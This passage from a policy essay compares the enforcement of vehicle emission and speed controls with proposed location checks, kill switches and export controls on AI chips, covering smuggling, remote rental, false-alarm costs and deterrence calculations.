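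Many sellers could not have paid much larger fines. In one group of EPA settlements, two small California companies that had sold 1,547 and 1,391 parts each paid $15,000, or roughly $10 a part, after showing that they could not afford more. That may be less than the profit on each part. An order to stop selling often has more effect than the fine, and the EPA's first court injunction against a maker and retailer of defeat devices probably had more effect than many of the fines.

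The EPA left defeat devices off its list of national enforcement priorities for 2024 to 2027. The trade association for car-parts makers welcomed this as recognition of the industry's commitment to compliance in SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*. The EPA could still bring cases, as it had before 2020.

### Can a platform be a seller?

In 2023 the government sued the online marketplace eBay over 343,011 parts that allegedly defeated emission controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *EBay Beats Clean Air Suit Over Selling Polluting Car Parts* (2024). A win would have pressured one large company to remove thousands of listings, which is far easier than finding every dealer.

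A federal judge dismissed the suit against eBay in 2024 on three grounds, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley (*EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay*). She held that eBay was not the seller of goods that other people offered on its site, and that its part in their transactions did not make it responsible for causing the violations. She also held that eBay was protected by Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for material their users post. The government appealed but dropped its appeal in April 2025, so the dismissal stands (Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay*).

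A company that makes part of the system has a weaker defence. EZ Lynk sold a device for vehicles, together with an online platform through which, the government alleged, customers obtained illegal software written by others. In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit considered whether the system was a defeat device and whether Section 230 protected the company anyway. It refused to end the case on Section 230 grounds because, as Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains, the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the unlawful software. The court ruled only on the allegations, so the company could still win at trial.

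### The end of criminal cases

On 21 January 2026 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, ordered federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. Some of the indictments were filed in 2025, under the same administration.

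The legal argument came from the appeal of a convicted repair-shop owner, Tracy Coiteux. Her lawyers said that the onboard diagnostic system, the software that monitors the emission controls, was not something the Clean Air Act "required to be maintained", and that tampering with it could therefore lead to civil penalties but not criminal charges. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed in an internal memo, arguing that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as at sale. The appeal court had not ruled when Blanche acted.

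The Justice Department publicly described the change as a matter of discretion. It cited efficient use of resources and a wish to avoid "overcriminalization" of environmental law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026), which also notes that such prosecutions had increased during President Trump's first term.

People who had already been convicted benefited too. In November 2025, Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. In July 2026, he pardoned nine people who had faced Clean Air Act charges (Scripps News' *Trump pardons 11 people, including several for Clean Air Act violations* (2026)). The December pardons that Lockridge describes covered another nine people and Power Performance Enterprises, which had pleaded guilty along with its owner. In March, a court released another seller,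 Rudy's Performance Parts, from probation and its unpaid criminal fines, according to its lawyers at Sidley (2026). The government did not oppose the request.

The government can still seek civil penalties of up to $45,268 per tampered engine, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting*. But it is also settling far fewer civil cases. The watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility counted 15 environmental settlements filed in court in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with 75 in the first year of his first term and 71 in Biden's first year. Only one of the 15 was under the Clean Air Act (PEER's *DOJ Ends Criminal Prosecutions of Vehicle Emissions Defeat Devices*).

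It is too early to know how much tampering will increase. The emission controls on a 2024 pickup were no easier to remove in February 2026 than in December 2025, but sellers now faced little risk of prison. A chip control that depended on criminal penalties could likewise become much less effective without any change to the chip.

### Sellers or owners?

Cases against sellers cover far more vehicles than cases against individual owners. The EPA's figures for 2020 to 2022 work out to about 4,000 violations per civil case, while a case against a pickup owner usually covers one truck. Federal officials therefore concentrate on makers, dealers, commercial fleets and shops that routinely remove emission controls.

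But shutting down a seller does not restore the trucks it has already altered. The EPA can't delegate enforcement of the federal tampering ban to the states, but many states have their own laws against tampering with vehicles or driving altered ones. They can find altered trucks at inspections and refuse to register them until the owners repair them. Many inspection programmes exempt new vehicles, though, and these would miss many altered trucks for years because so many owners tamper early.

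Action against sellers should usually come first, since it stops later sales at a low cost per vehicle. But if owners face no risk, demand remains and new sellers have a reason to enter the trade. British examiners who found altered trucks at the roadside could make the operator fix them or take them off the road, which a case against a distant software company could not do.

### How restricted chips reach China

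Smugglers of AI chips do not need to alter them, because the chips have no built-in control that would stop them from working in China. Smugglers rely instead on false buyers and destinations. Tachograph fraud is similar, since more than two-thirds of the convictions in Anderson's study involved false records and no tampering with the device.

Smugglers have had no reason to alter chips while false paperwork was enough, so the absence of altered chips is no evidence that a future on-chip control would resist tampering. Security researchers have shown that people with physical access to hardware can defeat some commercial chip protections.

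In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 over 2024 and 2025 together, which gives a yearly average above CNAS's middle estimate but within its range. Smuggling at the low end of that range would be a nuisance to American policy, but at the high end it would defeat much of the policy's purpose. Running in one cluster at 40% of their rated speed, 140,000 H100s would take three weeks to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while 10,000 would take ten months.

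The EPA had a better basis for its estimate of altered pickups because it could compel American companies to hand over their sales records. BIS can demand records from Nvidia and American server makers too, but it can often trace the chips only as far as a foreign reseller.

Some of the alleged smuggling involves people much closer to the manufacturer than a shell company in Malaysia. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote, and the case had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If prosecutors prove the charge, the case will show that checks on unfamiliar buyers are not enough, because an insider at a trusted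 supplier knows what the checks look for.

### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought Nvidia chips for its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting those sites. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

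Huang admitted at the hearing that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. But he said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted any, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public about diversion, which he denied.

Huang's defence rests on what Nvidia believed. The Clean Air Act sets a higher standard for sellers of defeat devices, who are liable if they should have known. US export rules also treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't safely ignore warning signs. A customer that keeps boxes away from inspectors is an obvious warning sign, although it might be protecting its clients' secrets. Nvidia responded by ending sales, but it had no control over the chips it had already delivered.

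The affair also strengthens CSET's case for an independent organisation to run location checks. Huang had not disclosed his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though he testified that he never gave her confidential information. Nvidia now says Fleet Intelligence will support BIS audits, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer from outside, according to IANS.

### Renting a chip abroad

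A Chinese developer can also rent chips that stay outside China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which Senator Tim Scott referred to reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He grouped this with smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" the rules.

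Export controls traditionally covered the shipment of a chip, so renting computing time on a lawfully exported one was often permitted. Legally, this was closer to Nvidia's sale of the H800 than to a shell company's false declaration, and the government again responded with a new rule, the remote-access rule of November 2026.

Renting can also be much cheaper than smuggling. On the same assumptions about speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million to rent at $2 an hour. Buying 30,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $900 million before the smuggler's premium, the building and the electricity. The buyer would keep the chips afterwards, but a developer that needs only one large training run has a strong reason to rent.

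A cloud company is easier to hold responsible than eBay was for the car parts sold on its site. eBay never owned the parts and could do nothing about them after a sale. A cloud company runs the chips, bills the customer every month and can see roughly how much computing power the customer uses. It can also cut off access at once, whereas a pickup with its emission controls removed may keep polluting for another twenty years.

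## Faults, overrides, repair and political support

Breakdowns give some diesel owners a reason to remove their emission controls. Some of the worst are deliberate power cuts, which the engine's computer makes when an American truck or tractor detects a problem with its exhaust fluid. Farmers and hauliers have complained so much that the EPA now proposes to stop requiring these cuts.

### Why a working engine loses power

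The fluid is the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. An engine runs just as well without it, so a driver would not notice running out. The EPA therefore discouraged manufacturers in 2001 from relying on the technology, according to *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), submitted by NRDC and seven other environmental groups. Manufacturers chose it anyway to meet the 2010 limits, and the EPA then issued guidance on how to make drivers refill the fluid.

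According to NRDC, a $3.50 gallon of diesel exhaust fluid treats about 50 gallons of diesel, which adds only 7 cents per gallon of fuel. Without the fluid, NOx emissions rise to 10 to 100 times the controlled level. The engine therefore warns the driver several times and then reduces its own power or top speed, which the industry calls a derate.

But the computer relies on sensors, and a failed sensor can give much the same signal as an empty tank. EPA acknowledges in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that engines sometimes cut their power when the tank holds enough fluid and emissions are normal. In 2021 a sensor error caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall. Many trucks slowed to 5 mph within four hours of a fault, which left drivers little time to find a workshop and could be dangerous on a busy road.

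On 12 August 2025 EPA (2025) urged manufacturers to install software with a much slower schedule.

| Vehicle | Before | First cut under the new schedule | Final cut under the new schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 5 mph within 4 hours | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours | 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
| Coaches | 5 mph within 4 hours | 10% less torque after 3,000 miles or 40 hours | 50 mph after 10,500 miles or 200 hours |
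| Heavy pickups and diesel cars | 5 mph within 4 hours | None | 45 mph after 4,200 miles or 80 hours |
| Tractors and other off-road machines | Idling only within 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours | 50% less torque after 100 hours |

The August announcement listed 100 hours for the first truck step, apparently by mistake. The 10-hour figure comes from EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Takes Additional Measures to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Issues* (2026). Heavy trucks also have a middle step, a 30% torque cut after 4,200 miles. The guidance covers heavy-duty engines already in use and new ones up to model year 2026, according to EPA's (2025) letter to manufacturers.

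The slower schedule gives drivers about four working weeks to arrange a repair, and those who abuse the delay gain little. A truck that travels 6.5 miles per gallon burns about 1,300 gallons of diesel in 8,400 miles. A driver who ignored the warnings for that distance would save 26 gallons of fluid, worth about $90, and would then be stuck at 25 mph. However, the truck pollutes heavily in the meantime.

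### From power cuts to warning lights

The EPA loosened the schedule before it knew how often the systems failed. It did not order 14 manufacturers to hand over warranty claims, failure rates and repair data for three model years until 3 February 2026. On 27 March, citing preliminary findings from those data, it confirmed that manufacturers could replace the fluid-quality sensor with one that measures NOx in the exhaust. This looks like an improvement, because a high NOx reading is more likely than a poor fluid-quality reading to mean that the truck is polluting. The Small Business Administration estimated that the change would save operators $13.79 billion a year.

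EPA went much further on 14 July 2026, when it published a *Proposed Rule* (2026) that would replace power cuts with warning lights and sounds in new diesel vehicles and machines. The agency is also considering letting manufacturers make the same change to engines already in use. According to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), the audible warnings would last 90 seconds at a time, and manufacturers could keep the present system through model year 2028. They could still cut power to protect the engine from damage. Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reported that fleets were waiting for a final rule in mid-November.

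Hauliers are divided over the change. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, welcomed the 2025 guidance because it would help drivers keep safe control of their vehicles, according to *EPA issues new DEF guidance to prevent engine derates, shutdowns*. The American Trucking Associations (ATA) agreed that power cuts can strand trucks but asked for a "balanced approach" that preserves environmental progress, according to Transport Topics' *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception*. Energy Marketers of America, a trade group for fuel sellers, accepted that diagnostic systems can mistake a broken part for tampering, but considered this an engineering problem that earlier EPA measures had already addressed, not proof that the emission control itself had failed.

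EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), a fact sheet on the July plan, says the changes would preserve almost 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 rule they amend. NRDC and other groups object that the agency never estimated how many drivers would stop refilling their diesel exhaust fluid if nothing forced them to. The groups calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, total heavy-vehicle NOx emissions between 2027 and 2055 would be 21% to 38% higher. At 20%, the increase would be 211% to 372%. The upper figures imply that each truck without fluid emits about 20 times as much as the average truck, so a small minority can cancel much of the reduction achieved by the rest.

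Nobody knows which percentage is realistic. Seven cents a gallon is a small incentive not to refill, and many fleets would refill anyway to protect their engines and warranties. But the EPA's own study estimated that owners had removed the controls from about 15% of comparable diesel pickups, which takes money and much more effort than ignoring a light. NRDC also criticises the agency for relying on research into seat-belt reminders. That research is a poor guide because a seat belt protects the person who hears the reminder, while the fluid mostly protects other people. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) argues that the plan would make compliance "effectively voluntary".

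The 2025 schedule and better sensors would remove most of the hardship while keeping the final cut. The proposal would also cancel a planned extension of warranties on emission parts. Van Ness Feldman points out that earlier administrations wanted longer warranties partly because an owner who doesn't have to pay for a repair has less reason to tamper. State inspections may partly compensate, since an inspector can refuse to pass a truck whose warning light is on.

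### Repair and tampering

Mechanics often have to override an emission control temporarily to find out what is wrong with it. For years, equipment manufacturers took the Clean Air Act's ban on tampering as a reason to withhold the necessary tools from farmers and independent workshops. According to EPA (2026), farmers therefore had to use authorised dealers, and many chose older machines without modern emission controls because they could fix those themselves.

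According to John Deere's *Why EPA Guidance Matters for Farmers and Equipment Owners*, the company asked the EPA in June 2025 to let farmers override the final power cut for repairs. The agency agreed on 2 February 2026 to allow this for all off-road diesels. On 29 June President Trump signed a memorandum on the "freedom to fix", which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), directed the EPA to clarify what owners may do to their own emission systems. Two days later EPA (2026) told makers of road vehicles to give everyone the service information and tools that their own dealers get, on reasonable terms, though the makers do not have to release proprietary software code.

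The law changed less than these announcements suggest. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) traces the main principle to 1974, when the EPA said that replacing an emission part is not tampering if the person has a reasonable basis for believing that emissions will not get worse. The 2026 guidance adds that a vehicle may leave its certified configuration during a repair if someone restores it before the vehicle returns to service. A dishonest owner can use the same tools and leave the vehicle modified, and an inspector would have difficulty discovering this in a remote field.

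Operators of AI chips will also need a quick way to clear faults, because hardware in large clusters fails often. If the manufacturer alone could clear a fault in a chip control, the operator would have to wait for the manufacturer's staff after each false alarm. If the operator could clear it, the regulator would want a reliable record of when and why. Tachograph law deals with this by giving approved workshops their own cards and requiring their work to be logged, although some workshops have abused that trust.

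### Speed assistance that drivers can overrule

The European Union requires a gentler control for cars than for trucks. Intelligent speed assistance has been compulsory in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system determines the speed limit using a camera that reads signs, a digital map, or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, the system flashes and beeps, makes the accelerator pedal vibrate or push back, or gently reduces engine power, depending on the manufacturer. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder or can switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start.

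EU rules require the system to identify the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in the approval test. A car that covers 12,000 km a year could meet that standard and still have the wrong limit, or none, for 1,200 km. This is tolerable if the car only beeps, but it would be dangerous if the car prevented the driver from going faster than 50 km/h on a motorway. Wrong limits are therefore a more serious problem for convicted speeders in Virginia, whose devices allow only brief overrides.

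Letting drivers overrule speed assistance reduces its safety benefit. Carsten and Tate, researchers at the University of Leeds, estimated in 2005 that it would prevent 37% of fatal accidents in Britain if no driver could exceed the limit, and about half as many if drivers could choose when to use it. Evidence on how drivers use the system comes mainly from trials that took place before the EU requirement. In a British trial with 79 drivers, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that the system reduced speeding, but that drivers tended to overrule it on the roads where it was most needed. Drivers who stood to gain most in safety were also more likely to overrule it. Volunteers in a trial may behave better than ordinary buyers, so the effect in daily use could be smaller.

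### The truck limiter and the drunk-driving mandate

In 2016 two US federal agencies proposed requiring the stricter kind of control, speed limiters, on new trucks and other vehicles above 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes). They estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year and a 60 mph cap would save 162 to 498. The Department of Transportation withdrew the proposal in July 2025, citing policy and safety concerns and gaps in the data.

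Trucking companies had been divided over the idea for years. The ATA, which represents many large fleets, petitioned for a limiter rule in 2006. Large fleets often limit their trucks' speed voluntarily to save fuel, so a mandate would have cost them little and slowed their competitors. OOIDA fought the rule, arguing that trucks moving slower than surrounding cars cause crashes. Its members often earn by the mile, so a lower top speed can also reduce their income. The safety objection deserves some weight because the European evaluation of limiters raised the same concern and could not measure it.

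The infrastructure law of November 2021 also directed NHTSA to require technology in ordinary new cars that detects impaired drivers without any action on their part and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. An estimate cited in the law found that this could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. Opponents in Congress and on social media called it a "kill switch", which suggests that the police or the government could turn off a car remotely. The law does not require remote shutoff, and the car's own system would trigger any intervention, as an interlock does.

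The House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the mandate in November 2023, by 229 votes to 201, and another in January 2026. By then NHTSA had missed its November 2024 deadline and still had not proposed a standard, so the law had survived but had not led to a device.

Some of the delay has a technical cause. Suppose that Americans make 500 million car trips a day and that the technology wrongly blocks a sober driver on one trip in 10,000. It would then stop sober drivers 50,000 times a day, sometimes on the way to a hospital. A court-ordered interlock can make more mistakes without losing public support, because it affects far fewer people and the public has little sympathy for them. A mandate for everyone needs a very low error rate to keep that support.

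### The "kill switch" dispute over chips

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 AI chip. According to a news report quoted by the security researcher Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia published a denial within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes it as an effort to reassure regulators and the public. The denial also responded to American policymakers who wanted such controls.

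Nvidia's denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a built-in kill switch to buying a car where "the dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake". Nvidia accepts optional software that customers control, such as a phone's remote-wipe function, but calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw. Its historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read encrypted messages. An AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw in 1994, and the chip never came into wide use.

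The brake comparison fits remote shutdown but not location checks. Nvidia's distinction has also become less clear since November 2026, when the company announced that Fleet Intelligence would no longer be optional for many foreign cloud companies. The program still can't change a server's settings.

The Chip Security Act, still a bill, would require location checks. It also says that it should not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip behave differently depending on where it is). This clause would not stop a manufacturer from choosing to add a kill switch, or Congress from requiring one later. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, therefore goes too far when it says that the wording forbids such mechanisms.

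Critics fear the second possibility most. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the original Senate bill would direct two departments to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It warns that an attacker who gained control of such a function could shut down hospitals or infrastructure that depend on the chips. The fear of later, stricter laws has some basis, since Representative Foster, who supports the current bill, plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

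The critics also object to location checks themselves. The same chips serve American government and military systems, so a weakness in the checking software could reveal where those systems are. The checks might use some processing power and electricity, and foreign buyers might prefer chips without them. Even with an accurate location, officials would learn little about who controls a server in Singapore.

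Supporters reply that Nvidia's chips already report their state remotely, and that location software would reveal less than the temperature and power data that operators collect. Under the bill, companies would hold the location data and alert the government only to credible signs of diversion or tampering. Dorsey (2026) adds in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a timed check can confirm a location without sending any of the customer's data. The Action Fund also argues that reliable checks would let the government approve more exports, because it would have less reason to refuse whole countries for fear of smuggling.

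The supporters have the better case on location checks, which would be a small addition to a remote-management system that customers already accept. The critics are much more persuasive about remote shutdown, because a mistake or an intruder could stop the work of people who had done nothing wrong. The critics' warning about foreign sales applies to both measures, since a buyer in the Gulf may not trust an American promise that the software only reports location.

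The parties also mean different things by "feasible". Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", while the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "potentially infeasible". They could both be sincere, because engineers can build a working check quickly, and prototypes already run on H100s, but nobody has shown how often a compulsory check would fail across millions of chips. Trade associations want proof at global scale before any requirement, and the Action Fund objects that there can be no such proof until somebody deploys the system. A requirement that began with reports alone would resolve this, because it would reveal the error rate while mistakes still did little harm.

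### Reporting, slowing or stopping

A chip that failed a check could send a report, run more slowly or stop. For a truck, these responses are increasingly severe. A truck with 15% less torque still delivers its load, but a little late. But in a large training run, all the chips wait for the slowest, so one chip at half speed can slow the whole run to about half speed until the operator replaces it.

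A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 30,000 H100s a little over three months. At $2 per chip per hour, the cluster costs $60,000 an hour, or about $140 million for the run. If the control wrongly stopped each chip once in ten years on average, the cluster would have about eight false stops a day, or 800 during the run. If each one halted the whole cluster for half an hour while the operator removed the chip and resumed from the last saved copy of the model, the run would lose 400 hours, worth $24 million, or about 17% of its total cost.

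| Response to 800 false alarms | What the operator loses |
|---|---|
| Report only | Staff time to answer 800 queries |
| Run at half speed, replaced after an hour | About 400 hours of the cluster's work, or $24 million |
| Stop, with half an hour to resume | About 400 hours of the cluster's work, or $24 million |

Operators already cope with failures on this scale. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or nearly eight a day, yet the cluster still did useful work more than 90% of the time. Good software could therefore reduce the time lost to each false stop to well below half an hour. But the control would increase the number of interruptions in a cluster like Meta's by more than half, with no benefit to the operator.

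A fault that hit every chip at once would be far worse, as the diesel sensor failure of 2021 suggests. If a bad update stopped a million chips for a day, the lost computing time alone would be worth $48 million at the same price. Customers who rely on those chips for medical or emergency services could suffer much greater harm.

A compromise modeled on the EPA's 2025 schedule would have a chip report a failed check at once and lose performance only if nobody resolved the problem for several weeks. The delay would matter little for export control, because a smuggled chip that stopped after four weeks would lose more than 98% of a five-year working life. It would matter much more for a limit on training, because the cluster of 30,000 chips could finish over a quarter of its run in four weeks. To stop a particular training run, a regulator would have to act faster and accept more false stops.

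The regulator would also have to decide who pays for those mistakes. When a sensor fails in a truck after the warranty ends, the owner pays for the repair and loses the day's work, and many owners have concluded that the control works against them. If chip designers had to compensate customers for false stops, they would have a strong reason to test the control thoroughly before turning it on.

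## How far the comparison holds

Most of the evidence on vehicle controls comes from machines that last for many years and are used on public roads. AI chips differ in both respects. The table compares trucks with AI chips. The truck figures come from the logistics news site trans.info, and most of the chip figures come from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales. The truck price and the numbers of truck makers and hauliers are rough figures.

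| | Heavy and medium trucks in the EU | AI chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 6.2 million on the road at the end of 2024 | About 20 million shipped by late 2025 |
| Price of one | About €100,000 new | $34,000 for an H100 at launch |
| Life | Average age 14 years | Probably 3 to 6 years in use |
| Makers | About seven large brands | Five main designers, nearly all using one manufacturer |
| Owners | Hundreds of thousands of hauliers, mostly small | Five companies own 71% of computing power |
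| Location | Public roads and depots | Data centres, with 72% of computing power in the US |
| Inspectors | Police and approved workshops in every EU country | Mainly the owner and supplier, and officials where the host country allows it |

Some vehicle rules cover far more machines than this. The EU had about 256 million passenger cars in 2024, according to Rematec's *2026 ACEA’s report, remanufacturing always at the forefront*.

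The two cases also differ in how much harm a single violation does. The EPA expected about 557,000 altered pickups to emit 570,000 extra tons of NOx, or roughly a ton each, and every altered pickup adds about the same harm. A server with eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about 1,000 years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so one diverted server contributes almost nothing to a large training run. But 3,750 such servers in one cluster could finish the run in a little over three months.

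### When cheating pays

Someone who cares only about money will cheat when

*G* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain, *C* the cost of cheating, *p* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds (*G* − *C*) / *F*, the break-even chance in the table.

| | American haulier, one truck for a year | Volkswagen, 11 million cars | Reseller, one eight-chip server |
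|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $1,080 of fluid, plus $2,000 of repairs (assumed) | $3.3 billion, at $300 per car (assumed) | $150,000, a 50% premium on a $300,000 server (both assumed) |
| Cost of cheating | $1,000 (assumed) | Almost nothing (assumed) | $20,000 (assumed) |
| Penalty | $5,000 (assumed) | $33 billion (actual total cost) | $900,000, twice the sale price (assumed) |
| Break-even chance | 42% | 10% | 14% |

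The haulier's fluid bill assumes 100,000 miles a year at 6.5 miles per gallon, with fluid adding 7 cents per gallon of diesel. The result depends mostly on repair costs. If the emission controls never broke down, the haulier would gain only $80 after paying for the tampering, and a 2% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. With repair costs unchanged, deterrence would still require about a 5% chance of being caught, even if the penalty rose to the legal maximum of $45,268 per engine. More reliable parts could therefore deter as much tampering as a very large fine.

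Volkswagen paid much more than its average per car in the United States and less elsewhere. Its American penalties and settlements came to about $33,000 per car, so a 1% chance of being caught would have outweighed a saving of $300. Elsewhere it paid roughly $1,300 per car, so the chance would have had to be about 23% to cancel out the same saving. The $300 may be too low for the United States, where supervisors thought they could not sell a diesel that met the limit. If cheating saved the whole profit on each car, say $2,000, the break-even chance there would be 6%.

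The calculation also treats Volkswagen as a single decision-maker. The supervisors who approved the software in 2006 could expect credit for a successful engine, while shareholders paid most of the cost a decade later. A chip designer's staff could likewise benefit from a decision whose penalties fall later on shareholders.

For the reseller, the penalty matters most. A server with eight H100s costs about $300,000, of which $272,000 is for the H100s at their launch price. A smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and CNAS notes that investigators can take years to uncover its activities. If the authorities could collect only $50,000 from that company, smuggling would be profitable even if they were certain to catch it.

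A chip control could change several of these numbers. Location checks would raise the chance of being caught. A run licence would reduce the gain, because few buyers would pay a premium for a server that might stop within weeks. Avellar argues that a mechanism can be valuable even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. In this example, adding $50,000 to the reseller's costs would lower the break-even chance of being caught from 14% to 9%.

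### A short list of companies and very large buildings

O'Gara and colleagues are optimistic about hardware controls largely because the industry is concentrated. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. High-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect phones, cars or washing machines.

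Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's chips provided more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips for every designer except Huawei, and three companies make most of the specialised memory. A regulator could get a control into most new AI computing capacity by persuading or compelling Nvidia alone to add it.

It is much harder to learn at the factory who will end up with the chips. Even a manufacturer that dominates the market may not know who its real customer is. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

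Chips also tend to sit in large, fixed buildings. The biggest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which projects that the leading one in 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how outsiders can follow the construction and operation of such sites from space, whereas a truck with disabled emission controls looks like any other truck.

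Smaller illegal clusters would be visible too, because the local utility would notice their demand for power. A modern AI chip uses about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. A cluster of 30,000 chips would therefore need about 60 megawatts, as much as some 50,000 American homes.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But knowing who owns the chips reveals little about who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power from cloud companies. And a smuggler is more likely to buy from one of the many smaller owners than from Microsoft.

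### Why trucks are easy to inspect

A truck can't earn money in a locked depot. It has to use public roads, where police in any EU country can stop it, even if it is registered in another. The owner also needs number plates and a current inspection certificate, which the authorities can withhold. Approved workshops depend on the state too, because they lose their business if it withdraws their approval.

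An AI chip runs in a private building, and customers use it remotely. After delivery, it may never cross a border again. Feldgoise told Tavenner that most chips American companies sell abroad also come from foreign factories, which makes it harder for US officials to notice a diversion or intervene.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves around 18% in other countries. American law could give inspectors access to the computing power in the United States, but the smuggling cases mostly involve those other countries, where inspectors need a foreign government's help.

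Distance also makes inspections expensive. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed location signals.

The EU dealt with this by having its members share the same rules and recognise one another's certificates. The closest equivalent for chips would be an agreement that let inspectors visit data centres in Malaysia or Singapore at short notice. The United States could offer easier access to advanced chips in return.

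### When the opponent is a government

The incentive calculation no longer holds when a state wants the chips. A government doesn't have to pay another country's fines, and it may value a lead in AI more than any sum of money. It can also refuse entry to inspectors, whereas a haulier can't stop the police from inspecting its lorries on the motorway.

States can also spend much more than smugglers. If a government spent $100 million on defeating a control in 500,000 chips, that would be $200 per chip, less than 1% of an H100's launch price. O'Gara and colleagues therefore say that protections may have to withstand attackers "up to and including state-level actors". Vehicle regulators have faced organised fraud and Volkswagen, but not a state attacker.

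*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. A country can use some of them on its own, while others require the monitored country to admit inspectors or accept agreed hardware. According to the paper, governments may find on-site inspections intrusive. If a government refused to cooperate, only the methods that need no permission, such as satellite imagery, would remain.

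O'Gara and colleagues still think that trustworthy controls could persuade governments to relax export restrictions, though they concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the controls first. CSET is more cautious about location checks, partly because it assessed what an American agency could do fairly soon, while O'Gara and colleagues set out research for mechanisms that may take years to secure. CSET's caution is the better guide for a decision that Congress has to make in 2026.

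### Rival suppliers

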